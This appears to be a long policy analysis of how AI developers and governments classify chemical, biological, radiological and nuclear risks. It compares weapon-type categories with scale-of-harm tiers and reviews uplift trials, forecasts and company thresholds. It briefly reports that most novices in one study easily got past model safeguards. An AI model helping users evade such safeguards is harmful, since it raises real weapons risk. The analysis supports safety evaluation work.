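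Planners also underestimated how deadly a pandemic could be. They expected 87,000 American deaths, in line with the milder influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, but COVID-19 later killed more than a million Americans. Anyone using the scenarios to compare tiers of harm would have judged a pandemic less deadly than a nuclear attack and only about five times as deadly as the chlorine release.

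### Dirty bombs and the cost of closure

The clearest model of mass disruption with few deaths is of a dirty bomb attack on a port. Rosoff and von Winterfeldt (2007), in *A Risk and Economic Analysis of Dirty Bomb Attacks on the Ports*, began with 36 possible attacks on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and used their own judgement to narrow them to two. They treated each plot as a project made up of tasks and estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that it would succeed. They then modelled where the radioactive material would settle and what closing the ports would cost.

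High doses would be confined to a small area. USC Viterbi's *New Terrorist Study Analyzes Attacks on Ports and Power Grids* (2007), a university summary of the work, estimates tens to hundreds of latent cancers, which appear years later. Economic losses could reach tens of billions of dollars, mostly because trade would stop while the authorities cleaned up.

That estimate depends on how easily shippers can reroute cargo and how long the ports stay shut, which is partly a political decision about how much contamination is acceptable. A Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) collection on port security models radiological attacks on the same ports, but it also includes an argument that previous port shutdowns had little effect on the economy. Strikes and lockouts are an imperfect comparison, because importers can anticipate them and nobody fears the cargo afterwards. Still, the argument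 is a good reason to treat the highest loss figures as upper limits.

Fear accounts for more of the loss in a city centre. Researchers at CREATE, a terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California, estimated that a dirty bomb in the financial district of Los Angeles would cost nearly $16 billion over ten years, mainly through psychological effects. They based those effects on a survey, which Decision Research's *RDD Attack on Los Angeles* describes. A national panel read about a dirty bomb and about an earthquake that killed 195 people, then answered questions about visiting, working in and buying from the city. The bomb put people off far more, even though in both descriptions the authorities declared the area safe after 30 days. People may not act as they say they would in a survey about an imaginary attack, particularly several years later, so the ten-year total is much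 less certain than the direction of the effect.

A RAND Corporation study, as summarised by the security news service OODA Loop, estimated that a nuclear explosion at the same port would immediately kill 60,000 people, expose 150,000 more to hazardous radiation, and cause ten times the economic loss of September 11. Policies that merge "radiological and nuclear" into one entry group this attack with the far less deadly dirty bomb. A threshold based only on deaths would separate the two but miss the dirty bomb altogether. A threshold based only on property damage might also miss the dirty bomb, since most of the loss would be from lost trade.

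### The UK register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It contains 95 risks and scenarios, from pandemics to cyberattacks on water companies, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

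They assess impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) gives these example bands:

| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
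| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each step up the scale represents about five times as many deaths and ten times the cost. The moderate band still ends at 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds in the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

The register groups CBRN attacks by both weapon type and scale. Officials write separate chemical, biological, and radiological or nuclear scenarios, then sort them into larger-, medium- and smaller-scale attacks. In the 2025 edition, the larger attacks scored 5 for impact, with a 1 to 5 percent chance within two years. The medium attacks scored 3 and the smaller ones 2, each with a 5 to 25 percent chance. The matrix in the 2026 guide raises the impact score for medium attacks to 4.

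Sorting risks by scale of harm suits the register's purpose of preparing for consequences that many risks share. For a given number of casualties, a hospital needs roughly the same number of beds whichever agent caused them. AI developers also need risks sorted by weapon type so they know what to test.

Outsiders can't see how the register's two groupings fit together. To protect sensitive information, the government publishes only the average score for each scale group. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, from an earlier online edition, describes all the weapon types together and even includes a nuclear event with catastrophic effects, so a reader can't tell which scenarios belong in the smaller-scale group.

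The top band is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the scale, because it has no upper limit. A chemical attack that killed 1,500 people would get the same impact score as a pandemic, and the register's pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. A scale for AI thresholds would need at least one more band above 1,000 deaths, and probably several.

How officials combine the seven dimensions matters most for mass disruption. The 2025 edition says officials combine the scores into one, while the 2026 guide says the most severe consequences drive the result. A dirty bomb that costs tens of billions of pounds but kills no one can count as catastrophic if the worst dimension sets the score, whereas averaging the dimensions would lower its score because of the low death toll.

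### Forecasts framed by a death toll

Older expert surveys often asked about weapon types. In a 2005 survey by US Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at about 50 percent. Readers can't tell from that figure, or from the US commission's 2008 forecast about WMD, which weapons the forecasters had in mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* starts from the harm instead. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The question mentions no agent or motive, and "human-caused" is broad enough to include accidents. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 78 percent with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They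 gave a baseline estimate and then revised it for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the experts' estimate was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent when they assumed that developers had made their safeguards hard to evade and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The 0.4 percent estimate also assumed that leading models would stay proprietary, so it doesn't apply to models that anyone can download and modify.

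Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher figure has therefore applied since then. Their mistake about timing shows how poorly they understood AI capabilities, which they were relating to risk, but it doesn't show that their estimate of the risk was wrong.

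Ten years without such an epidemic would barely help distinguish an annual risk of 1.5 percent from one of 0.3 percent. The chance of going that long without one is 86 percent at the higher risk and 97 percent at the lower.

The death toll in the question, 100,000, is also only a minimum for h. The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2 percent of 100,000). If such epidemics killed 2.5 million people on average, the same rise would add 30,000. The forecast is a good guide to whether a model crosses into pandemic-class risk but a much weaker guide to how bad that risk is.

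The choice of death toll can change which group looks more worried. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a forecasting tournament held in 2022. Biological risk experts expected more bioweapon attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000. Yet for human extinction from an engineered pathogen, the experts' median was 1 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.01 percent. The two groups disagreed most about extinction, which was the most extreme event and the one with the least evidence.

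### From a test result to expected deaths

A developer who runs a test learns something about ability, and needs a way to turn it into harm. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, builds one for a single narrow danger: an individual or very small group that releases a virus and starts an epidemic. The model multiplies six quantities:

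expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with relevant education and enough money. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of that group who could also overcome practical obstacles and avoid being stopped. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, and D is the number of deaths if it does. The first five quantities cover N and P in the simpler formula, and D is h.

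Righetti then asks what would change if an AI model passed two tests. In one, a randomised trial, AI help raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, from about 1 to 11 percent. In the other, expert judges rate attack plans that graduates wrote with AI help as satisfactory. The ranges in the table are 90 percent credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten if Righetti's risk model is sound.

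| Estimate | Baseline | After both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus and avoid being stopped | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Deaths if an epidemic occurs | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | The same |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers' expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

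The chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, less than the elevenfold rise in the number of capable people, because nearly all the newly capable people lack a doctorate in laboratory biology and Righetti assumes that they are much less likely to try than those who have one. If AI could also help find new viruses with epidemic potential, expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year, with the upper end of the interval at almost a million.

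The central figures are medians from simulations, so they don't multiply exactly. A 0.15 percent chance of 2.5 million deaths would give 3,750 expected deaths, but the table lists 2,000. The mean is higher than the median when a distribution is skewed toward high values, and a company that wants to limit expected harm should use the mean. The headline numbers are therefore probably too low for that purpose, even if every input is right.

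Righetti assigns a dollar value to each life, estimates the added harm at about $100 billion a year, and concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This treats the definition as a threshold for average annual harm. If the definition instead refers to the size of a single event, an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people meets it with or without AI, and the model only makes that epidemic more likely.

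Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report, and their median estimates were close to its own. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read the report before giving their estimates. The report also used the Forecasting Research Institute's survey as an input, so the similar results from the two projects are not independent.

### How much the assumptions decide

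A model that multiplies many uncertain steps can produce almost any answer. Righetti points to two analyses of nuclear terrorism, by Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, the critic of the WMD category. Bunn's illustrative figures gave a 29 percent chance of an attack within ten years. Mueller listed 20 barriers that a group would have to overcome. If the group has an even chance at each barrier, an attempt succeeds less than once in a million (0.5²⁰). If it has a one in three chance at each, an attempt succeeds about once in 3.5 billion. Only a small part of the gap arises because Bunn's figure covers all groups over a decade while Mueller's covers a single attempt. Mueller's method assumes that the barriers are independent, but a group skilled enough to overcome one is more likely to overcome the next.

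In 2008 a National Research Council committee reviewed the US Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism risk, which covered 28 biological agents. The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected the faults in it. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that assigns a probability to each branch of a possible attack. The committee objected that this treats terrorists' choices like the random failure of a valve. Terrorists watch what defenders do and may switch to another agent if a government protects itself well against the first, which fixed probabilities can't show. The committee also thought the model was far too complicated for anyone to check.

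Barry Ezell, Steven Bennett (who worked at the department) and colleagues replied in the journal Risk Analysis in 2010. They defended a role for event trees and argued that no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism. That is a fair defence of using event trees alongside other methods, but it doesn't answer the objection about adaptation. Righetti's model deals with the complaint about complexity, because it is much simpler and anyone can change its inputs on a public website. But it still takes R mostly from judgement. It also covers only one kind of attack, so it can't show whether a safeguard would push people towards another.

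R is the least certain input. Public records suggest about 0.3 plots a year involving the toxin ricin in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that the true figure was above 10. D matters nearly as much. Most of the methods that Righetti compared put average deaths per epidemic between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 400,000 and 1.1 million, so events that have almost never happened account for more than half of the average.

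These uncertainties affect ratios much less than totals. R, E and D appear in the estimates both before and after a model passes the tests, so if they stay the same, they cancel when one estimate is divided by the other. The ratio then depends mostly on L and O, which developers can study directly, for instance in trials with novices. The cancellation isn't perfect, because Righetti also assumes that some people become more likely to try once they are more likely to succeed. Even so, the claim that a given ability multiplies the risk several times over is much firmer than any claim about deaths per year. The ratio can therefore be enough to set a capability threshold, but a limit on expected harm requires the total.

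Insurers have the strongest commercial reason to estimate total losses accurately, but most don't try to. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, reports that the scale and uncertainty of possible CBRN losses far exceed what the industry can safely cover. Most property and casualty policies exclude these losses or tightly limit cover for them, except in countries such as France and Spain, where the law requires property insurance to cover them. The exclusions are generally based on weapon type, so an insurer can refuse a claim for a small chemical attack on the same ground as one for a nuclear explosion.

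## What tests of AI models can measure

Developers can measure part of P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by testing what a model knows and what people can do with its help. They have no comparable test for h, the harm from a successful attempt, which depends on the attacker, the agent, the delivery method, and how quickly doctors and governments respond. A model would get the same score on virology questions whether it later helped someone develop a vaccine, cause a small outbreak or start a pandemic.

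Companies test by scientific discipline even when their stated aim is to prevent severe harm. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies Meta's scheme, which sorts weapons by impact as well as type. One level covers medium-impact chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill, and another covers high-impact biological weapons in the hands of experts. But the tests measure skills such as designing and troubleshooting biological experiments, so their scores can't show whether a weapon is medium-impact or high-impact.

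### Why testing follows weapon type

The best-documented reason is that knowledge matters more for some weapons than for others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says the company narrowed its analysis from CBRN to chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can greatly speed up their development, whereas the main obstacle to radiological and nuclear weapons is access to materials. Weapon type is therefore a guide to whether a model's help would change P at all, and scale of harm is not. A nuclear explosion would kill far more people than most chemical attacks, but a model can't supply the material for one.

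Expected harm still affects which discipline is tested first. In a post on biological risk, Anthropic wrote that it made biological weapons a major initial focus of its testing because of their potential consequences.

The choice of what to test also depends partly on which tests are available. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) considers who might misuse a model and under what conditions, as well as what the model can do. It leaves out autonomous biological research and specialised biological models because there were no standardised benchmarks for them, though it acknowledges that these could give attackers "qualitatively different levels of uplift".

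Experts also specialise by weapon. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than a dozen specialists in fields such as virology and immunology examined its biological abilities, and two specialists in chemical weapons examined its chemical abilities, according to the system card, the document that Anthropic publishes with each model. It is reasonable to infer that this division of expertise helps to keep the tests separate, since few people could grade both kinds of work.

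Biosafety rules and export controls have long relied on lists of named pathogens, as Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues explain in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. These lists may have carried the old categories over into AI testing by giving test writers a ready set of agents to ask about, though this is also an inference.

Secrecy probably also matters for nuclear weapons. Anthropic works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks, and a company whose staff lack security clearance would struggle to write or grade questions about weapon design. But the company cites access to materials, not secrecy, as its reason for setting nuclear weapons apart. Some testing for biological risks is also secret, since a US memorandum of October 2024 told the Department of Defense to develop classified tests of whether AI models could worsen biological threats.

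President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also grouped weapons by type, with a particular focus on models that could make it easier for non-experts to develop or use CBRN weapons. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025, but companies kept the CBRN category. The order can't fully explain why companies use the category, because their first frameworks appeared at about the same time. Companies and officials probably both took it from older arms control language.

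### Question sets and attack plans

The cheapest tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The Frontier Model Forum says they are meant to give baseline indications of ability that can be compared across models, and they do this well. On a virology test with images, human experts averaged 22 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can carry out longer biological tasks as agents, and finds that they already match or exceed experts on some of them. Major AI companies use it before releasing models.

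Someone then has to decide what a score means. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, illustrates one way to do this with sample text in which eight experts confer over three rounds and agree that scores of 45 to 65 percent are moderately concerning and higher scores are highly concerning. Boundaries like these reflect what experts think an attacker could do with the model's knowledge, not how many people would be hurt.

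*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that developers should analyse the whole chain of an attack, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, instead of relying on tests of a model's abilities. Trials with human participants cover slightly more of that chain than tests of the model alone. In Anthropic's planning trial, participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only the internet, while other participants also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

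| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |
| Level set for stricter safeguards | 70% (implied) | 2.8 |

Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, but not by a clear margin. Its score, plus or minus 13 points, gives a range of 50 to 76 percent, or about 2.0 to 3.0 times the control score, before counting any uncertainty in the control score itself. Anthropic still applied the stricter safeguards, calling this a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

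The 2.53-fold ratio compares the plans' scores, not their chances of leading to a successful attack. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so it may be that none would have worked, with or without the model. A model that corrected the last fatal error in a plan might add only a few points to the score but greatly raise the chance of success. The trial provides even less information about severity, because the rubric grades the plan and not its consequences. Anthropic's case that such an attack would be catastrophic rests mainly on the record of past pandemics.

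*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of work, all of it on computers. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience spent up to 13 hours on longer coding tasks. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models as with the internet alone (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

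The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. A trial with unskilled users can therefore understate what a more experienced user would get from the same model. Nearly 90 percent of participants also reported little difficulty getting past safeguards to relevant information. That matters for P, but the study can't show whether the information would lead to a small attack or a large one.

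### From the computer to the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial found much less uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus, using a harmless one. Their only training was in safety and in using AI, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

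Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the clearest gap was in keeping cells alive, which 69 percent managed with AI and 55 percent without. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

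A null result from so few successes is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. AI users got further on average, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. With more time, some of that progress might have led to completed work.

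Zhang and colleagues tested some models of the same generation, so the gap between the two studies probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. Participants in the laboratory struggled to get accurate answers for some tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising and find hard to put into words.

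Researchers still disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments which rely on this barrier create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a large bomb, and they document three models from 2024 giving accurate guidance on virus work. The laboratory trial partly supports each side. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, a task experts had expected to be hard because of tacit knowledge, but very few people in either group finished the whole sequence.

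For expected harm, the trial is best read as an estimate of one factor in P, the share of novices who can do the bench work. It left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. It also used models from mid-2025, so its upper limit of 2.62 does not apply to current ones. The trial did not measure h because the virus was harmless, and success would have shown the same laboratory skill whether the eventual agent could infect one person or millions.

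### A threshold defined by severity

Anthropic's second weapons threshold directly tests whether scale of harm can work as a trigger. It covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In its February report, Anthropic concedes that this threat is "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations" and that it has no detailed account of which kinds of AI help would matter most. It relies instead on proxies, which are harmless tasks that use some of the same skills.

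| Proxy in the February report | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on engineering harmless organisms | 0.60 | 0.14 for people with doctorates |
| Analysis of genetic sequencing data | 0.73 | 0.62 for experts |
| Difficult problems in biological data analysis | 0.62 | 0.57 for humans |
| Six short computing tasks | Above the upper limit on three | Limits set for the test |
| Experts write a protocol for a known virus | 5.6 critical failures on average | 1.8 or more counts as reassuring |
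| Experts write reports on new biological workflows | No report worried every reviewer | None |
| Specialists question the model for two days | Fast and broad, but not reliably original | None |

Claude beat the human score on all three tests that had one, but Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold. It based this decision on the remaining trials and on specialists' opinions of the model's originality and judgement. The decision may well have been right, because scoring well in data analysis is very different from developing an unprecedented weapon. But another company with the same results could have reached the opposite conclusion.

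The link between these proxies and severity is also unstable. By April, Anthropic had dropped the questions on harmless organisms, which its work with specialists had superseded. It had also dropped the short computing tasks, because of doubts about how they were set and scored, and moved the virus protocol trial into its evidence on known weapons. Within two months, three of the seven proxies had stopped counting towards the threshold for novel weapons.

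Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, provided a replacement test. It asks participants to predict how well genetic sequences will work and then design better ones, and the company had given the same problem to 57 people since 2018. On average, Claude Mythos Preview did better than three quarters of them. Anthropic calls this ability necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences, and points out that it could contribute to many different threats. The test could therefore show that risk is rising across biology without showing how severe the worst outcome has become.

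It makes sense to use proxies because someone would have to make a newly designed agent to find out whether it works, and if it proved severe, the test would have created the danger it was meant to detect. Pannu and colleagues report that the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests because of the risk of accidents.

The judgement has become harder since February. In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 was also below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By August the company had rewritten the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold now applies when a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, instead of when it can "significantly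 help". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this leaves out other ways a model could contribute.

The new wording is closer to what a test can measure, because specialists can compare a model with an expert but can't observe a catastrophe that has never happened. Even so, Anthropic placed the later Claude Mythos 5.1 below the revised threshold "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* warns that the tests behind this decision may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons.

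A threshold based on harm is hardest to apply to novel weapons, because there are no past cases from which to estimate their severity. For a known pathogen, researchers can estimate the likely severity from past outbreaks and test only whether a model helps. The lack of a link between test results and severity is therefore a strong objection to using scale of harm alone for unprecedented weapons, but a weaker one for pandemics caused by known agents.

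### Choosing tests by their worst outcome

Developers can still use severity to decide what to test. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed this in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), when the published evidence on AI and biological weapons was limited. Two small studies had tested whether people using language models from 2023 planned attacks better than people using search engines, and neither found a statistically significant difference.

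Pannu and colleagues proposed asking whether a model meaningfully raises the likelihood of high-consequence harm, whatever the user intends. They meant harm from biological work that could cause a new pandemic in people, similar epidemics in animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm. Their main reason was that once harm on that scale begins, there may be little chance to stop it. They thought "bioweapons planning" was the wrong thing to ask about because the phrase is ambiguous and leaves out too much. It also fits language models better than models trained on genetic sequences, which may be useful for dangerous research without being able to write a plan.

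This groups risks by scale of harm, but only within biology. It covers laboratory accidents, which the word "weapons" leaves out, and crop and livestock diseases. It gives lower priority to toxins and pathogens that don't spread because their effects are "self-limited", in the later version's term. It therefore divides risks by transmission, which also separates epidemics from chemical attacks in the statistics of large events.

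*AI and biosecurity* (2024) also called for mandatory tests of advanced biological models for pandemic-level risks before release. The Center for Health Security (2024), a Johns Hopkins University centre where several of the proposal's authors worked, urged the US AI Safety Institute to prioritise the same risks. It warned that the institute's definition of chemical and biological models included many that could not cause harm on that scale.

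The peer-reviewed version of the proposal adds that tests should measure abilities without reference to particular pathogens. A list of agents goes out of date and can make people feel safer than they are. This advice is sound for anticipating new threats, but following it makes severity harder to establish, because the same ability may apply to both mild and deadly agents.

Reflection, an AI developer, made the opposite choice in a small planning trial. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how novices tried to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. That virus was already known to have caused a pandemic, so the trial didn't have to establish how severe the threat was. But the trial covered only one virus, and Reflection warns that the result may not apply to other biological threats. The trial also compared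 Beam with another AI model, not with the internet, so its result can't be compared with Anthropic's 2.53.

Anthropic specified the scale of harm in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Specialists worked with the model on biological scenarios much worse than COVID-19 and on chemical scenarios with more than 3,000 casualties, then rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. In a separate trial, ten PhD biologists each had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophe with the model's help. Graders found no plan that had both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed.

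These exercises measure only the model's contribution, while severity is assumed. Anthropic set the assumed severity separately for each weapon type. COVID-19 caused millions of deaths, so the biological scenarios are at least a thousand times as severe as the minimum for chemical ones. Anthropic describes the chemical minimum as exceeding the worst known terrorist attacks, but it exceeds the Tokyo subway attack only if mild injuries don't count.

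Researchers have extended the same priority beyond tests. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts biological data into five levels by how much each type could contribute to abilities that raise pandemic risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assigns biological AI tools to risk tiers, which it calls heuristic, based on their ability, accessibility and potential consequences. It rates automated laboratory work as high-risk on the grounds that the consequences grow with the system's autonomy and access to tools. This estimate of harm is inferred from ability, so it isn't independent evidence of severity.

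### Lesser but likelier attacks

A programme built around pandemics could neglect the kinds of attack that actually happen. Most recorded CBRN attacks used chemicals, and the recent biological ones used toxins, so the proposal would give priority to neither kind. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary biosafety practice gives more attention to common, less serious risks, which is the reverse of what they recommend. They argue that testing a model for every possible biological misuse would take too much effort, so developers should begin where the harm could be greatest.

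Expected deaths support that order. The chemical attacks in Tin and colleagues' data killed about 19 people a year. If AI increased that toll tenfold, about 170 more people would die each year. Righetti's central estimate is that an AI model that passed two demanding tests would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year from deliberate epidemics. This modelled estimate is very uncertain, and the laboratory trial did not find the uplift that one of the two tests requires. But it is about 70 times the increase from chemical attacks, so pandemics would still come first even if the estimate were much too high.

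Anthropic also ranks chemical weapons below biological ones. It argues that an attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. The argument is plausible for a small group, but Bhopal and Halabja show that it doesn't hold for every chemical release.

The objection is much stronger when developers exclude other risks rather than just giving them lower priority. An attack that killed or seriously injured 51 people could meet the casualty threshold in California's law while being far smaller than a pandemic, and a developer that tested only for pandemics would have no evidence about it. Such tests would also miss the bomb-maker in Brent and McKelvey's case study, even though he is their main example of an amateur who mastered difficult technical work. Mass disruption gets even less attention. None of the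 human trials measures economic loss, and Anthropic's focus on weapons that depend on knowledge leaves out the dirty bomb.

Pannu and colleagues do not recommend such exclusions. They want developers to assess every ability on their list, starting with those that could lead to pandemics. Testing costs also make a mixed approach practical. A company can run question sets for each weapon type on every new model, because these are cheap and automated. Long trials with human participants are slow and expensive, so most of them are best reserved for transmissible agents. Anthropic takes a modest version of this approach to chemical weapons, using a few specialists, monitoring, and filters that block the most dangerous requests. Two or three specialists can notice an obvious danger, but they are too few to establish that a model gives little help.

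## How AI developers define their weapons thresholds

AI companies' thresholds determine which test results count. Their wording is also evidence about the two groupings, because companies have had to apply their definitions to real models and have revised them as a result. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have both removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds that trigger safeguards. Google DeepMind has expanded its thresholds from biology alone to all four weapon types. Meta tried to define its thresholds by starting from the harm.

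### Anthropic: from four weapon types to two

In May 2025 Anthropic still treated CBRN weapons as one category. Its lower threshold applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, acquire and use a CBRN weapon. This threshold set no minimum level of harm. In March 2025 Anthropic had added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

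Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced both. The new lower threshold concerns the same people but covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The new higher threshold covers novel chemical and biological weapons. The revision shortened the list of weapon types and added a test of harm.

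Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy gives no reason for leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons. They guess that Anthropic may have come to see these weapons as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gave a different reason in a footnote to its February risk report, saying that materials limit these weapons more than knowledge does.

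In the formula N × P × h, Williams and Freund's guess is about h, the harm from a success, while Anthropic's reason is about P, the chance of success. The guess would fit a dirty bomb but not a nuclear explosion. Anthropic described its narrower focus as "for the time being", and its usage policy still forbids help with all four weapon types.

The test of harm is hard to apply. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it intends the term's ordinary meaning, not any statutory definition. No recorded chemical attack has come close to causing harm on that scale. Yet chemical weapons are on the list, so an evaluator who found that a model helps beginners with a known nerve agent would have to decide whether the weapon type or the scale of harm determines if the model meets the threshold.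 The policy gives no casualty figure to help with that decision.

### Why Anthropic puts pandemics ahead of chemical attacks

Anthropic's lower threshold doesn't distinguish between a known chemical weapon and a known pandemic virus, but in the February report the company gave priority to biological threats with pandemic potential. It argued that the consequences are large enough to make the expected harm substantial even if few people attempt an attack, and that a model could remove some of the obstacles, including a lack of knowledge and skill. Anthropic uses this ranking by scale of harm to guide its tests and safeguards, although the ranking isn't part of the threshold.

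Anthropic ranks chemical weapons lower because a catastrophe would probably take many separate attacks, each of which could alert the authorities. This argument is strong if each attack is like the typical ones on record but weak if each is like the worst, and it also depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. The UK register calls an event catastrophic above 1,000 deaths. An attacker who killed 14 people each time, as in Tokyo, would need about 71 attacks to reach that level. If the police had a 10 percent chance of ending the campaign after each attack, the chance of completing all 71 would be about 0.06 percent (0.9⁷¹). With 200 deaths per attack, as in the Ugandan case, five attacks would be enough, and the chance of completing them would be 59 percent. The 10 percent is invented, but most other values would also produce a contrast between the two cases.

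It also does not count against a definition that a single attack can meet, such as the one in California's law. Anthropic says it addresses such definitions in separate compliance documents, so the company may treat a chemical attack as catastrophic for legal purposes but as a lower priority under its own policy.

The lower priority means less testing. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons testing for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. It inferred from the model's scores in biology and organic chemistry that the chemical risk was no greater than that of Claude Mythos Preview, which specialists had examined. That inference is reasonable if general ability and ability with chemical weapons rise together, but nobody checked that they had.

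### From "far beyond" COVID-19 to "comparable"

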